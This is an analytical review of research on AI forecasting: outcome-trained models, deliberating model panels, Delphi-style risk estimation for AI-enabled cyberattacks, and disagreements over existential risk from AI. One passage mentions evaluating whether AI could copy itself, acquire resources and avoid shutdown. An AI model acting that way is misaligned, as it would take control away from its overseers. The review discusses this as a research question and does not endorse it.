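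The figures are Brier scores, and rows with different test questions can't be compared. The 0.190 score comes from combining seven forecasts, which somewhat favors it in the comparison with o1. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on the same questions, so its traders were still much more accurate.

### Better reasoning or better numbers

Outcome training clearly improves forecasts, but a Brier score can improve without better reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-32B's probabilities on the 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 22 percentage points (0.2175). Shifting each group of similar forecasts by that group's average error would have lowered the Brier score by at least 0.2175², or about 0.047, which is roughly 70% of the 0.068 improvement from training. In practice, someone would have to estimate the shifts from earlier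 questions, but the model's reasoning wouldn't have to change.

Some training methods also push models towards extreme probabilities. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a model makes one forecast of 0% and another of 10%. Nine times out of ten, the event doesn't happen, and the 0% forecast's squared error is lower by 0.01. When the event does happen, its squared error is higher by 0.19, so the 10% forecast is better on average. A method that rewards whichever forecast did better, regardless of the margin, will favour 0% nine times out of ten. Ranking pairs of forecasts has this flaw, and so does the standard version of group relative policy optimisation, which divides rewards by their spread within each group and so makes small and large differences count about equally.

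In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, the model trained with the standard version put 39.3% of its forecasts within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%. One trace ended, "Therefore, unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some of the model's text was gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for it.

The models trained on ranked pairs also made more extreme forecasts. The share of the DeepSeek model's forecasts that were within about 22 points of the outcome rose from 23% to 33%, and the share that missed by more than 71 points rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The more extreme forecasts improved accuracy overall. But the control used random rankings, which don't consistently favour extreme forecasts, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from making forecasts more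 extreme.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *ALPHABET*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news and forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates before the event resolved. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so they used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for every answer and can reach 2. On 230 later events, training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626. A version trained on only one date per event, with the same number of updates, scored 0.668.

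Ye and colleagues then saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, and gave both sets to models that could not search:

| Model reading the articles | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |

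The articles found after training were slightly more useful to every reader, by 0.011 to 0.016. Training improved the model's forecasts from the articles more, by about 0.06 when both versions read the same ones. But the trained version was already 0.035 better with no articles, so more than half of that gain could come from more sensible default probabilities. The remaining 0.025 or so is the best sign in these experiments that outcome training can improve how a model weighs evidence.

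One version of the system kept a notebook of its beliefs, evidence and open questions from one forecast date to the next. It did no better than the version without a notebook (0.630 against 0.626). Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm rewarded each forecast separately, so it gave no credit for notes that improved later forecasts. A developer who wants a model to keep good records of its reasons may need to reward it for how useful those records are later.

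### Training on human forecasters' reasons

Nobody seems to have published a forecasting system trained on the reasons that human forecasters write, so no direct comparison with outcome training exists. The nearest case is *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), in which Halawi, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on 6,000 examples of forecasting reasoning. Models wrote the examples, and the researchers used human forecasts only to filter them, keeping reasoning that led to a better forecast than the human crowd's.

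Halawi and colleagues warn that selecting forecasts that beat the crowd can cause overconfidence. If an event has a 10% chance and the crowd forecasts 10%, any lower forecast will beat the crowd 90% of the time, so many of the selected examples will be too extreme. Ye and colleagues also mention AutoCast++, which learned from people's timestamped forecasts, but those forecasts are numbers without the forecasters' reasons.

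Giving models advice about how people forecast has not helped much either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested prompts based on human forecasting methods and found little effect, though the models it tested are now old. A prompt written by a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, appeared to make forecasts worse, but the researchers did not correct that result for the number of prompts they tested. Training on many worked examples might still succeed because, unlike prompting, it changes a model's weights.

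Some suitable human material exists. For *ForecastBench* (2024), a set of forecasting questions for comparing people and models, 39 superforecasters each made forecasts on 20 questions from a pool of 200, for a total of about 780 forecasts, or roughly four per question. About halfway through the nine-day experiment, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. The experiment collected the parts of a deliberation record that a developer would need, but 200 events are few, since confirming the benefit of one kind of revision can take 500. A developer could use such records to teach a model the format of a good forecasting discussion and then train it on thousands of outcomes, much as Kim and colleagues used 500 dialogues before reinforcement learning on number puzzles.

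### When forecasting models discuss

Models can also discuss a question while forecasting it, which tests the value of discussion rather than the value of training on it. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Each model forecast alone, read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then forecast again. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

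Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of these models. The models in each group received either the same background information or different pieces of it.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
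| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The one significant improvement, of 0.020, is about 4%, which is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It would not be significant under a strict correction for running four tests, which would require a p-value below 0.0125. However, discussion helped the mixed groups with the same information and seemed to hurt the identical ones. The difference between those effects is 0.040, about 2.5 times its standard error if the two sets of results are independent, which is moderately good evidence that variety matters.

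Shared errors would explain this pattern. If three forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the error in their average is

σ²(1 + 2r)/3

With independent errors (r = 0), averaging removes two thirds of the variance. At r = 0.6 it removes only 27%, and at r = 1 it removes nothing. Correlated errors also limit discussion. If one copy of a model overlooks a reason why an event is unlikely, the other copies will probably overlook it too, and discussion may just make them more confident, as it can with people who agree from the start.

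Using different models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer. In one set of tests, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so mixing models could become less useful as they improve.

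Schneider and Schramm expected discussion to help most when each model had different information, since the models could then pool it. The information came from summaries of comments that human forecasters had posted on Metaculus. Giving a model all of it before any discussion reduced log loss by 0.038 in the mixed groups, but with a standard error of 0.039. The summaries may have been useless or may have helped several times as much as discussion did, so the experiment can't show whether models are good at sharing useful facts.

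Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested this with news articles and three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. In their main system, all three copies read the same half of the articles on a question, and the researchers divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged arguments and the articles they cited, but not their probabilities. This system had a Brier score of 0.165 over 250 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.182 when every copy read everything and the copies also shared their probabilities. In the second setup, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of the disagreement between the copies, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

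Li and colleagues credit the divided evidence, but the score on the same questions was also 0.165 when every copy read all the articles and did not share its probability. On a second set of questions, hiding the probabilities barely helped (0.243 with or without, to three decimal places), while dividing the articles as well lowered the score to 0.221. Both changes seem worth making, because a model that sees its peers' probabilities can move towards them without considering their reasons.

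The discussion contributed little. When the articles were divided among the copies but the copies exchanged nothing, the average of their forecasts scored 0.170, not significantly worse than the 0.165 with discussion. Giving every question a 23% chance, the share of these events that happened, would have scored 0.178, which is better than the copies did when they read everything and shared their probabilities.

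### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as professional human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals at Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

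| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

When Wilson ranked everyone individually, human professionals took the top four places. Choosing good bots mattered more than having many. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

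Bots have done even better in an open contest. In August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) showed a bot called laertes leading the summer Metaculus Cup. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems went on to take the top two places. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

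The comparison with superforecasters is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, relies on human forecasts that the institute last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the conclusion and argues that AI systems rely on market prices, so their forecasts move with the market even when it overreacts to news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. It also cites large leads over AI for Metaculus's professional forecasters, but those leads had almost disappeared by 2026.

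The objection about market prices is serious, though. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, on questions where they could see a market price. None demonstrably beat the price after allowing for the number of tests, and 442 did worse. The superforecasters' median did not demonstrably beat it either. A market price already combines the judgements of many people who have read the news and argued about it, so a model that copies the price benefits from their reasoning without learning to do any of it.

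## Assessing risks that have no recorded outcome

Developers can train forecasting models on outcomes because most forecasting questions eventually get an answer. Rare or unprecedented risks provide almost no outcomes to train on. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance of happening this century and another gives it 0.12%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score their forecasts. If it doesn't, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 80% and the second 99.88%, so the result favours the second by only 1.25 to 1.

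Many risk estimates are conditional rates, such as the chance that an attacker with certain skills succeeds against a certain target. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, distinguish these rates from forecasts of single events. One successful attack is consistent with a rate of 5% or 60%, and the rate changes when the assumptions change.

The case for learning from people's reasons is strongest when a risk has no recorded outcome, because answer-only training then has no outcomes to learn from. The case is also hardest to prove for these risks, because calculating a correction rate or a loss rate requires knowing which changes of mind were corrections. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a similar problem in forecasting tournaments, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard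 to find.

For decades, engineers have estimated the chance of unprecedented accidents by breaking a catastrophic failure into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces this method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. It works when people can list the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody listed. Even with a complete list, there are no data for some of the probabilities, so analysts usually ask a panel of experts to estimate them.

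### How an expert panel reaches an estimate

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts make estimates in rounds. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the reasoning behind any outliers. The experts revise their estimates privately, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Anonymity should weaken the influence of the most confident or senior member, which misled some of the groups discussing puzzles. But the method is slow, with three rounds typically taking three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

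The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) asks experts for private estimates before and after a discussion. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used it with nine security experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each quantity, each expert first privately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed one another's numbers and reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters. Afterwards, each expert gave a second private estimate, and the researchers combined these.

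Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an attacker with a capable AI assistant gets into a hospital's network:

| | Estimates | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60% | 21% | 10% | 20 points |
| Second round | 8, 10, 12, 18 and 40% | 17.6% | 12% | 12 points |

The experts' estimates clearly converged, but the mean fell while the median rose, so whether the discussion made the panel more worried depends on which measure is used.

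The convergence doesn't show that the panel became more accurate either. If the true rate is 10%, the mean's error falls from 11 points to 7.6, while the median's rises from zero to 2. If the true rate is 50%, the mean's error rises from 29 points to 32.4, while the median's falls from 40 to 38. The experts could also have converged without learning anything. If each had moved 40% of the way towards the mean without reading anyone's reasoning, the spread would have shrunk by 40%.

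The reasons are more informative than the numbers. The expert who said 60% may have known that the hospital's backups use the same passwords as its main network. In that case, the others should have raised their estimates a lot, and the fall to 40% was a mistake. Or that expert may have assumed that the attacker already had an employee's login, in which case 60% answered a different question and should have fallen further. The numbers would be the same in both cases, so a model trained on them alone might learn only to move towards the middle.

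### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone in a Delphi study with language models. They gave each of five copies of a model a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and had another model act as the facilitator. The procedure takes so little time and money that an analyst can repeat it whenever the evidence changes.

Lorenz and Fritz couldn't check estimates of real risks, so they used a proxy with known answers. Three public benchmarks record how often various AI agents succeed at security tasks. The researchers hid one result at a time, showed the panel the rest, and asked it to estimate the missing one. The estimates from the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and missed by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing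 the average of the remaining results would have missed by 12 to 20 points.

However, this test used only a single round, and the five panellists never saw one another's estimates or reasons. Its results show that the average of five separate answers from one model was accurate, but they can't show that deliberation helped. Repeating the test with a second round would be an easy way to find out whether sharing estimates and reasons improves the result.

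On BountyBench, one of the three benchmarks, agents were much better at some kinds of task than others, so guessing the average for each kind gives a correlation of 0.79. Within each kind of task, Lorenz and Fritz found that the panels' correlation was 0.71, compared with the overall figures of 0.95 and 0.97.

On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were negative when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark. This can happen because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that always guessed that average would have a correlation of −1. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, so the panels seem to have relied on knowing which AI systems are more capable. That knowledge is useful, but it is quite different from knowing how often criminals will attack hospitals.

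The panellists were less good at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value in 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals, since nobody asked the panellists for a particular level of confidence. A decision-maker who planned only for values inside the ranges would be unprepared for the true value in 20 to 61% of cases.

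### What a second round does to model panels

Lorenz and Fritz did use two rounds when they repeated three studies that had originally used human experts. One was the study by Murray and colleagues, to which Fritz had also contributed. In that replication, they measured how far apart the estimates were before and after the panellists received the facilitator's summary:

| Average difference between estimates | First round | After feedback |
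|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Feedback removed about four fifths of the disagreement within a panel but hardly any of the disagreement between models. Someone who saw only one model's final estimates would think the question was nearly settled. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the differences between models. This fits the evidence from forecasting, where discussion among copies of one model did little to improve accuracy.

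The personas added little variety. In another replication, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas, and the estimates changed by an average of only 2 to 3 points. Two panels of human experts who answered the same questions had differed by 16.6 points. Because human panels can differ this much, agreement with one of them proves little. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of the first panel's on average, so they must have been at least 11 points from the second's.

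The third replication, about melting ice sheets, shows another limit of using experts as the standard. Under strong warming, both models' median estimates of the sea-level rise from melting ice by 2050 were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. When the researchers added observations from after the experts' study, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11 to 28%, which took them further below the experts' figures for strong warming. The model may have been right to lower its estimates, since the experts never saw that evidence, and agreement with an earlier panel is least useful as a test when new evidence has become available.

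The best evidence that written reasons are useful comes from the ransomware study, where they revealed a misunderstanding. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom of $550,000, and the panels had to estimate how AI would change the size of the ransom. Four of the five panellists in each model panel started from $165,000 (30% of $550,000), which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. The models' estimates therefore looked far too low.

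Lorenz and Fritz read the rationales and found why the models' estimates differed from the experts'. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. From the numbers alone, the original difference would have looked like a real disagreement about ransoms. But that difference gave the researchers a reason to read the rationales. If the models and experts had misread the question in the same way, the researchers could have mistaken the agreement for evidence that the estimates were sound.

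Human rationales can also leave things out. Like the models, the experts in this study moved towards their panel's average, but they rarely mentioned it when explaining their estimates, whereas the models did so more often. A model trained on the experts' explanations would learn the stated reasons, but not that some of the movement probably came from seeing what the rest of the panel thought.

### Where model and human panels disagree about cyber risk

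Murray and colleagues wanted to know how much AI increases the damage from cyberattacks. They built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it does. The human experts worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. Five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the same quantities.

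The model panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of other quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. These differences compound because the quantities are multiplied together to calculate total risk. If the panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attack are each half the experts', its estimate of total risk will be an eighth of theirs, even if both agree on the chance of success. In the study, the experts' estimates implied a far larger increase in total risk than the models' did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

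The model panellists also varied less than the experts did, and their estimates sometimes contradicted the instructions. The researchers described the hardest task that a hypothetical AI system could complete and explained that the system could also complete all the easier ones. A system that can complete a harder task should therefore never help attackers less, yet for some quantities the panel's estimates fell as the task became harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that the models may have reacted to how relevant each task seemed to the attack. The human experts made fewer errors of this kind, perhaps because they saw all the tasks at once, but one gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having ignored that figure.

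In two of the nine scenarios, the model panel's estimates implied that current AI reduces the total risk, partly because the models' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original figures. This matters a great deal when most of the harm comes from rare, very large losses. If an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $50 million, the average cost is $5.9 million. A narrow range around $1 million would miss most of that risk.

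Murray and colleagues also tried a second round with the model panel, but it did not significantly change the quality of the estimates, so they used one round. Therefore, neither their study nor *Scalable Delphi* provides evidence that exchanging reasons makes model panels more accurate. The human workshop can't show whether it makes people more accurate either, because nobody knows the true values.

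### Months of argument about AI risk

The largest record of people arguing about unprecedented risks comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to be accurate and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts, but neither group persuaded the other much about AI.

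In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, institute researchers scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The first two rows below are median forecasts that remain open, and the last two are probabilities that the groups gave to things that have since happened:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
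| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average for four results on AI progress, including the Olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. This is only limited evidence that the experts are right about extinction, because the four results are closely related. All of them depended on language models improving faster than people expected. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on the cost of clean hydrogen and on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

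The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. On this evidence, a developer can't use short-term scores to choose whose arguments about extinction to learn from.

Evidence about longer forecasts is scarce. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. On some of these questions, experts' 25-year forecasts were more accurate than simple historical rates, though much less accurate than their forecasts for two years or less. Unlike advanced AI, borders and nuclear status change slowly and have a long history.

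### A second attempt to find the source of the disagreement

Critics of the tournament suggested that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, using an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. This included regular video calls in which participants had to summarise each other's views.

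At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI.

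Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. It is also not unusual for such projects to change few minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, only about 34% clearly reported that anyone had changed their beliefs. Another 41% or so gave answers that the surveyors classed as complicated.

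Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%. The researchers did not ask how far people would move if several cruxes resolved together.

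A sceptic's low estimate of a risk also limits the chance they can assign to raising it substantially later. Their current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore assign at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The concerned group and the sceptics had similar views about AI's long-term effects, despite their different headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed mainly about how quickly change would come, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how far to trust a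 long theoretical argument without real examples. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many species that died out after humans arrived.

### Why good reasoning may not produce agreement

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the economist Robert Aumann's result that two rational people must have identical estimates if they start with the same prior beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate and that the other is rational. The assumption of shared priors is doubtful in practice, and the two groups in the collaboration clearly had different starting points, so the result does not rule out a disagreement as large as theirs.

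When two people start with different priors, a good argument can widen the gap between their estimates. Suppose both agree that some new evidence is three times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Each should then triple their odds. Someone at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, moves to 50%. Someone at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, moves to 0.3%. The gap doubles from about 25 points to about 50, although both people understood the evidence and responded correctly.

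The failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that anyone reasoned badly, and it doesn't show that everyone reasoned well, because stubbornness or group loyalty would produce similar numbers. One of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new information, but they can't rule out social pressure.

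### What a model should learn from an unsettled argument

A developer could train a model on one side's estimate, but without an outcome they would be choosing that side based on their opinion or the participants' credentials, and the tournament gives little support for using credentials. The groups' medians also depended on who was recruited. The organisers chose the sceptics partly because they had given extinction less than a 1% chance, and they chose concerned participants whom they expected to forecast more than 10%.

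Averaging seems fairer and has a good record on ordinary questions. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. However, nobody knows whether the errors of two camps with opposite starting points would cancel out. The result also depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%. A model trained on either number would learn a precise figure that depends more on the choice of method than on any argument about AI.

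The most useful thing to learn is where the sides disagree. People can then replace one disputed number with several conditional ones and discuss each separately. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in a survey from May and June 2026, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

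Suppose two people accept both of those figures and consider only those two scenarios. If one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it 80%, their overall estimates should be 3.6% and 8.4%. They then disagree only about the speed of progress, which they will be able to check by 2030. If their estimates are further apart than this, they must also disagree about something else.

A training example could follow the same pattern. The model would read a side's starting assumptions and new evidence, and learn to predict how that side would revise its estimate and why. The collaboration's participants recorded forecasts of this kind for 33 short-term questions, most of which resolve by 2030. Developers could then check whether people revised their views as they had expected to. This test has answers, but it is imperfect because it measures understanding of the debate instead of the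 size of the risk.

Applying this approach to every disagreement would be a mistake. The ransom question had a correct reading, so a model should learn to give that reading rather than describe both interpretations. Bad arithmetic, misread questions and false statements should count as errors, even in an argument that has no final answer. The training set should also include plenty of questions with demonstrable answers, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every dispute as a difference in starting points.

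People who use the model may still want a number, and the most honest answer is probably a range with reasons. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and a single figure would hide how much of the uncertainty comes from not having seen the die. A model could report that informed people's estimates of existential catastrophe from AI range from well under 1% to more than 20%, and explain which assumptions lead to each end.

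Sometimes the decision will be the same across much of that range. One of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity. Someone deciding whether to pay for a safety measure may only need to know whether it is worth its cost at the low end of the range. If it is, they don't need to wait for the two sides to agree.
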